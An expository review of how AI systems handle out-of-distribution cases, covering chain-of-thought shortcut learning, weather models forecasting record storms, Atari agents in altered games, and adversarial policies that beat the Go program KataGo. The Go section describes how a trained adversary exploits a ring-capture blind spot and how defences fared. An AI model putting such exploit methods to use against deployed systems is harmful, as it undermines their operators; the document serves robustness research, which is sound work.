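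Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a preference for simple rules. Suppose a model must recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and it trains on every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits all the data and may be simpler than a rule that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. A model that reads the full text of its reasoning has more material for forming such shortcuts.

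To test this explanation, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. Both models scored 100% on familiar problems. When they made the two values differ, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value as its answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, scored 87.3%.

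Yang and colleagues conclude that "seeing more can make the wrong rule easier to learn". An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem. They prove that a chain-of-thought network can imitate the recursive one with little overhead, and with enough data the two do about equally well on problems like those in training.

The recursive model's success also depends on training coverage, but of subproblems rather than whole problems. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model reads only the current subproblem and answers it correctly in training, it will answer correctly whenever that subproblem recurs, however long the whole problem is. The proof does not cover new subproblems. Accuracy fell most on the longest solutions, where some of the separate contexts were longer than any in training.

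The worked solutions also helped the model a great deal by marking where each subproblem began and ended. In a mathematical proof or a large program, finding a good way to divide the problem is often much of the work.

### Facts that never appear in a chain

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, tested whether a model can use a fact in a chain of reasoning after seeing it only in isolation. Their artificial world had 64 entities and eight relations, with 512 facts specifying where each relation leads from each entity. The model had to start at a given entity and follow a list of relations in order. The training data included every fact on its own, but some facts appeared in none of the worked chains. Each test chain used at least one of these omitted facts.

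A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) did better on these chains after training on a mixture of single facts and worked chains than on either alone. The worked chains never contained the omitted facts, and the single facts gave no practice in taking a second step. So the model transferred some of what it learned from one kind of example to the other, which Marcus's network did not do from copying to reversal. The transfer was incomplete, since in a version with sentences about 32 people, the best accuracy fell as the researchers omitted more facts from the worked chains.

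The best mixture depended on the length of the chains. In a simplified model, Huang and colleagues proved that the best weight on single facts is approximately

$$\beta = \frac{1}{2 - z + \sqrt{z^2 - z + 1}}, \qquad z = L(1-q)$$

for chains of $L$ steps when a share $q$ of the facts is missing from them. If half are missing, the best weight is 50% for two-step chains and 58% for four-step chains. It may seem odd that longer reasoning calls for more practice with single facts, but long worked examples use up the training budget and leave less room for a broad range of facts.

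Mixing also helped in a more realistic test. Huang and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter language model on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text. It predicted solutions to school mathematics problems best when 20% of the text was worked reasoning. Training only on worked reasoning gave far worse results, but that run repeated the same material about 36 times, which probably explains much of the gap.

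### Counting the combinations

A model cannot learn every combination from examples because there are too many. Suppose that a field has 1,000 basic operations and each problem requires a chain of five, with repeats allowed. The number of possible chains is

$$1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$$

*Neural networks that overcome classic challenges* (2024) notes that the best language models learn from trillions of words, while children learn from millions. A corpus of 10 trillion words that contained only worked chains of 50 words each, with no repeats, would hold 200 billion chains, or 0.02% of those possible. A model that reliably solves randomly chosen chains must be doing something other than recalling them.

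The same corpus could easily cover the shorter sequences inside the chains. For example, a chain of five operations contains four neighbouring pairs, so 250,000 chains could in principle include all one million pairs.

| Operations in a row | Possible sequences | Minimum number of chains to include them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 333 million |
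| 4 | 1 trillion | 500 billion |
| 5 | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

The corpus is large enough to contain every run of three operations, but not every run of four. Whether a chain counts as covered therefore depends on the length of the runs we compare.

Calling every new combination out-of-distribution would give systems too much credit. Lake and Baroni point out that the great majority of sentences occur only once, even in a large corpus. By that standard, nearly all use of language would be out-of-distribution, just as nearly all new photographs lie outside the convex hull of the training photographs. If the training process can draw any of the $10^{15}$ chains, they are all inside its support, and success on a new one is ordinary generalisation from a sample. Handling new combinations is not remarkable in itself, since even a pocket calculator adds pairs of numbers that nobody has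 added before.

But a model that has learned the parts cannot necessarily combine them. The SCAN networks had learned "jump" and "twice" and still could not carry out "jump twice". Recombination goes beyond the training data when training excludes something specific and the model succeeds anyway. An experimenter could leave out every chain in which one particular operation follows another, keep an operation out of chains altogether, or train on five steps and test on ten. A model that passes one of these tests may fail the others, so researchers who claim that a model handles new combinations have to specify what was missing from its training.

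It also matters whether the model is given the chain or has to find it. Carrying out five named operations requires only that each step be right. If the problem states only the goal, the model has to choose among $10^{15}$ chains, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32,000 years. A model that finds a suitable chain quickly must have learned which operations suit which problems, though its training data may have covered that too. Finding the chain is often the hard part of research mathematics, where a new proof may consist entirely of known steps. Reinforcement learning may teach this skill to a model that already has the separate skills.

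## Events stronger than any in the record: the case of AI weather models

A storm can be new to a model simply because it is stronger than any in the training data. Weather forecasting is the clearest natural test of whether a model can handle this kind of novelty. The main training dataset is public, so researchers can check how strong its strongest storms were, or remove those storms and retrain the model. Physics-based models provide a comparison, because the equations they solve apply in the same way whether or not a storm exceeds the historical record.

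Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines past observations with a physical model. Each training example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one moment with its state some hours later, typically six:

$$x(t + 6\,\text{h}) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

Here $x$ contains quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure at about a million points around the globe, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. To forecast five days ahead, the model makes 20 predictions in a row and uses each one as input for the next. It contains no equations for the motion of air, so it has to use past storms to learn how they grow.

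### Retraining without the strongest cyclones

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are rated from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed, and stronger ones have lower pressure at the centre. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet without the strongest cyclones. They removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which excluded a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above.

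The test used 20 later storms whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. The researchers also trained versions of the model on other selections of data, training each version five times from different random starting values.

| Strong tropical cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| All, with a random quarter of the data removed | About the same |
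| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

The model trained without strong cyclones failed badly at forecasting them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts began with the storm weakening, and none had the pressure falling to 980 hPa, while almost all forecasts from the models trained on strong cyclones went below 970 hPa. Yet the model trained without them did about as well as the full model on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

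This model's training data still included very low pressures, from the many deep storms outside the tropics. A check based only on the worldwide range of pressures would therefore have counted the Category 5 storms as covered. But storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different process than tropical cyclones do, and their winds are less closely tied to their central pressure.

The way the researchers removed the data may have made the failure worse. They also had to delete the 12 hours before each drop below 988 hPa, so every tropical storm of 990 hPa left in the training data stayed above 988 hPa for at least the next 12 hours. The training data therefore contained many storms that stopped short of that point and none that strengthened past it, just as the training data for Marcus's network contained only numbers ending in 0. In a complete record, far fewer storms would mislead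 the model in this way.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model because retraining is expensive, but they expect others that learn in the same way to have the same limitation. They doubt that a missing physical constraint explains the failure, because even the fully trained model did not reproduce the normal balance between wind and pressure near storm centres, yet it forecast strong cyclones much better.

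### Extrapolation and translocation

When the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data, the model could still forecast some strong cyclones there, apparently because it had learned how they develop from examples in other oceans. The transfer was incomplete. The version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the full model on only 3 of 13 storms there. Its training data also had only about half as many strong cyclones overall, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the gap.

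Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, call this second ability translocation. In translocation, a model forecasts an event that is new to one place from what it learned about similar events elsewhere. In extrapolation, it has to forecast an event stronger than any comparable one in its training data.

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 mm in 24 hours to one station, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The rainfall was roughly twice the highest in the training data for the region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead.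 The review also points out that a record-breaking event at one location may have good analogues elsewhere in a global model's training data.

Whether the Dubai storm was out of distribution therefore depends on whether location counts as part of the case. The experiments with separate oceans are better evidence of translocation than one successful forecast, because the researchers controlled which storms were in the training data. The experiments also show that translocation is a real form of generalisation, since the model receives indirect information about location, such as terrain, and could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

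### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of many local records. For every land point and calendar month, the paper took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. Weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, though one heatwave can account for many of these cases.

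One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use. The AI models mostly did better than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost all lead times, especially in the first few days.

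The AI forecasts were too cool during record heat, too warm during record cold and too calm during record wind. The models also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the old extreme. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

However, a forecast that gives the average of the possible outcomes would show the same pattern even if it were as good as possible. Suppose certain conditions lead equally often to 36, 38 or 40 degrees, and the local record is 37. The average is 38, so that is the forecast. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 39, so the forecast is on average 1 degree too low. On days that break it by more than 2 degrees, the temperature is 40, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low. The forecast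 looks worse as the margin grows because we have selected days that turned out hotter than the average for those conditions.

The AI models in this comparison are trained to minimise average error, which pushes them towards predicting extremes less often. HRES simulates a single possible future, so it predicts extremes more often but also gives more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the operational GraphCast with HRES on cases in which both forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

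Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature, the ranking depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. The AI models had smaller errors on records when measured against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors when measured against the analyses its own forecasts start from. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset. The evidence that AI models underestimate records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature, but even for wind it does not prove that missing training data are the cause.

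### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts, so researchers can check how much probability they give to a record. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them on the land weather of 2022 against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For a heat record $r$, their main score was

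$$\int_r^\infty \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than $z$ and $x$ is the actual temperature. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ equals 1 if $x$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and both missed records and false alarms raise it.

Two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold records. For wind records, three models did better and one did 29% worse. The advantage for heat grew to between 55% and 62% when the threshold was two standard deviations above the old record. But only 28 cases exceeded that threshold, and the improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, Google's WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble by a related score. The result for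 cold is more convincing, because all four models did better than the ensemble on the 203 cases that were equally far below the old record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that AI models had an advantage on heat records in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Weather station measurements also showed an advantage, but a smaller one. In that comparison, 62% to 63% of records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, and 50% to 52% were hotter than every forecast from the AI models.

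The comparison also depends heavily on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the European Centre's operational analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the AI models no longer had a consistent lead.

These results count against the claim that AI models generally forecast local temperature records worse than physics-based models do. They do not contradict the cyclone experiment, because neither of the studies behind them removed comparable events from training, and a local heat record may be ordinary weather elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say they cannot rule out limits on extrapolation.

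### Better paths and weak winds on 178 cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. They could compare 41 storms from the 2025 season. For about 90% of these, the best model, FGN, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. GenCast, another AI model, did so for 78%.

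Forecasts of strength improved less. FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in the first part of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. But the AI models reproduced the tendency for storms with lower pressure to have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind strength was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data.

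The models may forecast weak winds partly because they learned accurately from their training data, ERA5, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Their forecasts remained close to ERA5 in strength even after further training on operational analyses with stronger winds.

These findings are consistent with the earlier experiment. The cyclones occurred after the period covered by the training data, but they ranged from Category 1 to Category 5, and the researchers withheld no category from training. FourCastNet also forecast paths well without any strong cyclones in its training data, because a cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Some paths are unusual, however. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall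 but did worse on rare sudden turns.

### Generating storms beyond the training data

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld extreme events from training. Their model, StormGen, learns from ten years of hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas. Given the first hours of a storm and a description of the desired storm, including its duration and peak rainfall, it generates possible continuations. Engineers could use these to test flood defences.

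The researchers removed from the training data the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. For each one, they generated 32 continuations from the storm's opening rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms based on the training data. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations matched both its duration and its peak rainfall to within a factor of 1.25. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

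For Hurricane Harvey, StormGen generated continuations from a single hour of rain. The median continuation brought 268 mm to two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. StormGen tends to produce storms that are too long and too wet, which would also help it reach the withheld region.

StormGen can therefore produce storms outside the range of its training set, which FourCastNet could hardly do once strong cyclones were removed from its training data. But the tasks differ, because FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme, whereas StormGen's input specified an extreme storm. The withheld storms were also extreme in their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included storms as long and others as intense. Some of StormGen's success may come from recombining durations and intensities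 already in its training data.

A harder test would remove all storms above a given peak rainfall from the training data, whatever their duration, and leave the severity out of the instructions. StormGen would then have to give extreme continuations a higher probability for storms that became extreme than for storms that began similarly but faded.

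## Game-playing agents in new levels and altered games

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data, whereas a weather model learns from existing records. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, determines which situations it encounters. An agent that always turns left in a maze learns nothing about the right-hand side, however long it trains. Games are convenient for studying this because researchers can generate new levels, alter one feature of a game, or train an opponent to look for weaknesses.

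### Testing agents where they trained

For years, researchers in deep reinforcement learning mostly tested agents in the environment they were trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the classical problem was to improve by trial and error in a single environment. In that setting, generalisation meant handling states the agent had not yet encountered.

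The most popular benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, encouraged this habit. It is a collection of Atari 2600 video games from the 1970s and 1980s. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) write in *HackAtari* that it is popular because its challenges are varied, it takes little computing power, and nobody designed the games to suit an experiment. But the games offer few variations, and their source code is not public, so researchers could not easily write new ones.

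The usual test includes some randomness. The emulator repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, and each game starts after up to 30 idle steps. An agent therefore cannot succeed by replaying one fixed sequence of button presses, but it never has to deal with a different maze or opponent. Kirk and colleagues report that agents trained in a single environment did badly in slightly altered versions of it, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting state changed.

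### A family of environments

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward, and a distribution over starting states. The agent tries to maximise its return, the total reward over an episode such as one game.

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of these environments, indexed by a context $c$. The context may be the random seed that determines a level's layout, or a physical quantity such as gravity. It stays fixed during an episode and can affect everything except the available actions. If $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, the generalisation gap is the difference between its averages over the training and test contexts:

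$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{train}}[R(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{test}}[R(\pi, c)]$$

A small gap is not enough, because an agent that presses buttons at random also has a gap of about zero.

The test contexts may be new levels from the generator that made the training levels, as in an ordinary held-out test. They may also lie outside the training range, as when an agent trains under normal gravity and is tested under half of it. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies a hard version of this problem, in which the agent does not observe gravity or friction directly and must rely on its observations and past actions.

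Kirk and colleagues add an intermediate case, which they call combinatorial interpolation. In their example, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 during training while gravity stays at 1, and gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. An agent that then faces both at 0.5 has trained with each value, but never with the two together. Kirk and colleagues define combinatorial interpolation by the convex hull of the training contexts, but their example lies outside the hull, because friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 in every training context. The example lies inside what Marcus called the training space, where each value has occurred somewhere in training, so whether the agent is interpolating depends on the definition.

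### How many levels are enough

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a random seed. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where they trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. The performance gap between training and test levels shrank as the training set grew, but it was still substantial with fewer than 4,000 levels and had not quite disappeared at 16,000.

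Procgen extended the approach to 16 games in 2020. In some of them, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The standard Procgen test that Kirk and colleagues describe is much stricter, with 200 training levels and 25 million training steps. Agents average 125,000 steps per level, which gives them ample opportunity to learn each level separately.

As with language models, the gap could shrink because the agent learns a better rule, which may be easier than learning thousands of separate solutions, or because some training levels closely resemble the test levels. The number of training levels alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

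The seed used to generate a level does not indicate how similar that level is to others. Seeds 7 and 8 may produce very different levels, while seeds 7 and 9,000,000 may produce nearly identical ones. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely only on procedural generation because seeds do not let researchers specify how a test level differs from the training levels. They recommend generating some features of each level and letting researchers set others, such as the number of enemies or the strength of gravity.

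Training on more levels also cannot stop an agent from relying on a pattern that all the levels share. In CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, and Delfosse and colleagues note that agents can learn to run to the end instead of to the coin.

### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers who train robots in simulation cannot avoid a distribution shift. They often respond with domain randomisation, drawing new random values for properties such as friction, lighting or the weight of an object in each episode. As Kirk and colleagues explain, the hope is that a wide enough range of simulated contexts will bring the training distribution closer to the real one.

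This deliberately widens training coverage. Suppose a real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6. A robot trained only at 0.8 has to extrapolate, but one trained on values between 0.3 and 1 has practised on floors much like the real one. If the second robot walks well, its success shows that the engineers chose a suitable range, but it is weak evidence that the robot could walk on ice or on a loose carpet that the simulator does not represent.

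Randomisation also works only for the features that someone thought to vary. An agent can keep relying on a misleading cue if the cue is just as reliable in every randomised version.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues describe agents for the Atari game Pong that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball's height, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. Ordinary play did not reveal the shortcut, because the two heights nearly always matched. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network, did not reveal it either, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played as intended.

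The researchers exposed the shortcut by changing the game. They could not edit the source code, so they worked out which of the console's memory cells hold each object's position, colour or speed, and overwrote them during play. In the altered Pong, the opponent freezes after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. This should not make the game harder, but the average score of agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, fell from 16 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21.

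PPO agents trained on the altered game from the start scored 18.1, so the method could learn to play without the shortcut, but the original game did not require this. The same was true of Ms. Pac-Man, where moving trained agents to another maze reduced their average score from 2,312 to 456, while agents trained in other mazes reached 2,228.

### Simpler games and lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so that added difficulty would not explain a drop in an agent's performance.

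The researchers tested six kinds of agent that learned from the screen image: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three variants of DQN. All had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 926 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers also recruited people online, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. The table shows average scores before and after the change for eight of the 15 games in the human comparison.

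| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
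| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Asterix: hero replaced by Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |

Raw scores can mislead, because a change may also alter how many points are available. In the Obelix version of Asterix, even random play scores nine times as much as in the original. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of random play, $R$, from the agent's score, $M$, and measure the relative change as

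$$\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

where the primes mark the altered game. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Applying the formula to the study's raw scores gives 14 games for DQN, 13 for PPO, and 12 and 13 for the two relatives of DQN that played all 15.

One of IMPALA's ten losses, in Bowling, is doubtful. Its score rose from 45 to 62, which counts as a loss only because random play scored 90 on the altered version. IMPALA's performance also hardly fell in Pong, and its average over all the altered games stayed above expert human level. It uses a more elaborate network than the other agents in the study, and Blüml and colleagues conclude that network design mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm.

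### Why the agents failed

Blüml and colleagues attribute the losses to shortcuts. The evidence is good for Pong, because the change breaks one specific link and the agents fail as predicted. Most of the other changes do not identify a shortcut as precisely.

A red boxer, for instance, is a new input. The boxer had the same colour in every training frame, so the data didn't show that colour was irrelevant, just as the training data for Marcus's network didn't show that the last digit could change. The PPO agents also received the screen in greyscale. Colours that people easily tell apart can have almost the same brightness, so some colour changes may have made an object hard for the network to detect.

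In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys, and trained agents tend to punch monkeys instead. The altered version removes the monkeys, so an agent that never learned to reach the joey scores nothing. In the earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents also scored zero after training directly on the version without dangers. That version is easier for a person who knows where to go, but it may be harder for an agent that discovers its task through rewards, because the first reward is now far away.

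### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If networks fail because they rely on the wrong pixels, giving them a list or map of the objects on the screen might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several such object-centric agents, all trained with PPO. One received only masks showing where objects are. It scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of boxer, and in Breakout it scored 259 with the original colours and 256 with a red paddle and ball.

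Those masks do not contain colour, so recolouring the game did not change this agent's input. The designers had built in the assumption that colour does not matter, which made the agent robust to recolouring but did not help when the game's behaviour changed. With the cars stopped in Freeway, the same agent's score fell from 33 to 0, and without dangers in Kangaroo it fell from 8,425 to 0. In Pong, its score fell only from 19 to 12 when the opponent froze, so the object masks seem to have made it less dependent on the opponent's paddle.

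The best object-centric agents were SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on relations between objects. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, and about 20% overall. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing a game in terms of objects helps but is not enough.

### What the human players brought with them

People improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze, which would mean that people had also partly memorised the level.

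The comparison favours people. They always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and they could learn from their mistakes during the 15 minutes that counted, whereas the agents had stopped learning. People could also read the aim of the game in the instructions, and could see from the example page for Freeway that all the cars would be standing still. The agents had to infer the aim from the score and had no warning of the change.

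The measure also compares each player with its own earlier performance, and players who start badly have more room to improve. People improved in Pong but still lost by an average of 12 points, whereas IMPALA won by 6. In the altered Breakout, IMPALA's score fell by three-quarters but was still about seven times the human score.

Prior experience matters even more. The participants, who were 33 years old on average, knew what a road is and that stationary cars are safer than moving ones, and many had probably played other video games. Although this version of Freeway was new to them, they already understood how to cross a road with stopped cars. By the standard applied to language models, they succeeded partly because their earlier experience covered the situation.

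The result still counts against the agents as they were trained, since most of them had not learned to cross a road without traffic after 926 hours of Freeway. It does not show that people would generalise better from the same data, because no person has had only the agents' data. For a fairer test, researchers could train agents on hundreds of other games first, or give people a game with unfamiliar-looking objects and controls that follow unfamiliar rules. If people then lost their advantage, much of it would have come from experience.

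### An encircling trick in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. With 64 visits per move, it plays better than any human.

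*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a way to defeat the Go program KataGo. The researchers trained an adversary program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then to surround and capture the ring, which KataGo did not defend until too late. The strategy won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and could still win when KataGo used 10 million.

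The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, and its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to use it without a computer's help and beat several of the top programs.

### Three attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these networks and tried two further defences. In one, they trained a program and its adversary in turn over nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which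 can relate distant points directly.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

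Every defence failed against a newly trained adversary, though the defences did make attacks harder, and more search helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits instead of 4,096. Another new adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program from the nine-round experiment. It won 81% of its games against that program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

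The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one, with a longer ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. Human players find the differences subtle and the new versions no harder to stop. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An attack exploiting it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but became less effective when KataGo searched more.

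In 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known imperfections of programs that teach themselves. KataGo has since become stronger, and its training project announced new networks on its website in March and April 2026. It is unclear whether the latest versions are still vulnerable, because the website gives no results against ring attacks and the tests by Tseng and colleagues end with the network of May 2024.

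In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone handicap in his favour and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory instead of fighting. Before the match, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he said that nobody could currently beat an AI without a handicap. He meant in ordinary play, and he was probably right about that. However, the ring attack had beaten earlier versions of KataGo without a handicap by leading it into positions that ordinary play hardly ever produces.

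### Out of distribution or unvisited

A ring of stones is legal in Go, and the board, pieces and aim are the same as in training. In this respect, ring positions are less new than a Category 5 storm was to a weather model whose training data contained only weaker storms. *Explore-Go* (2024), a reinforcement learning study unrelated to the board game, distinguishes reachable from unreachable generalisation. Ring positions are reachable in the ordinary sense that legal moves can lead to them.

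Self-play programs choose some moves at random to explore, so these positions may lie inside the support of the training distribution. But if a trap takes 20 moves, each of which KataGo would play once in 100 times, the whole sequence has a probability of $10^{-40}$. KataGo's 93 million training games would almost certainly not contain it, so the resulting position is, for practical purposes, out of distribution with respect to the opponent's behaviour.

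Thinking in terms of contexts leads to the same answer. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can treat other players as part of the environment's dynamics. On that view, KataGo trained against only one kind of opponent, itself, so the adversary is a new context.

Self-play can also keep such a gap from closing. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it will not attack its opponent's rings, so its self-play games never include the captures that would correct the error. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer shared it despite having a very different network. Storms are missing from a weather model's training data by chance or by the experimenter's choice, but here the agent's own mistake keeps the corrective examples out.

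Training on ring positions taught the program to handle those rings, and it took few resources compared with finding a new attack. However, the program did not learn the general rule that a ring can be captured like any other group, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation. If the only problem had been that the program had not visited these positions, training on them should have solved it. A shortage of examples might explain the failure in the official networks, because 0.08% of KataGo's recent output of 314,000 games a week would be only about 250 games. It is a poor explanation for the program in the nine-round experiment, which played 18% of its games in each round against the latest adversary.

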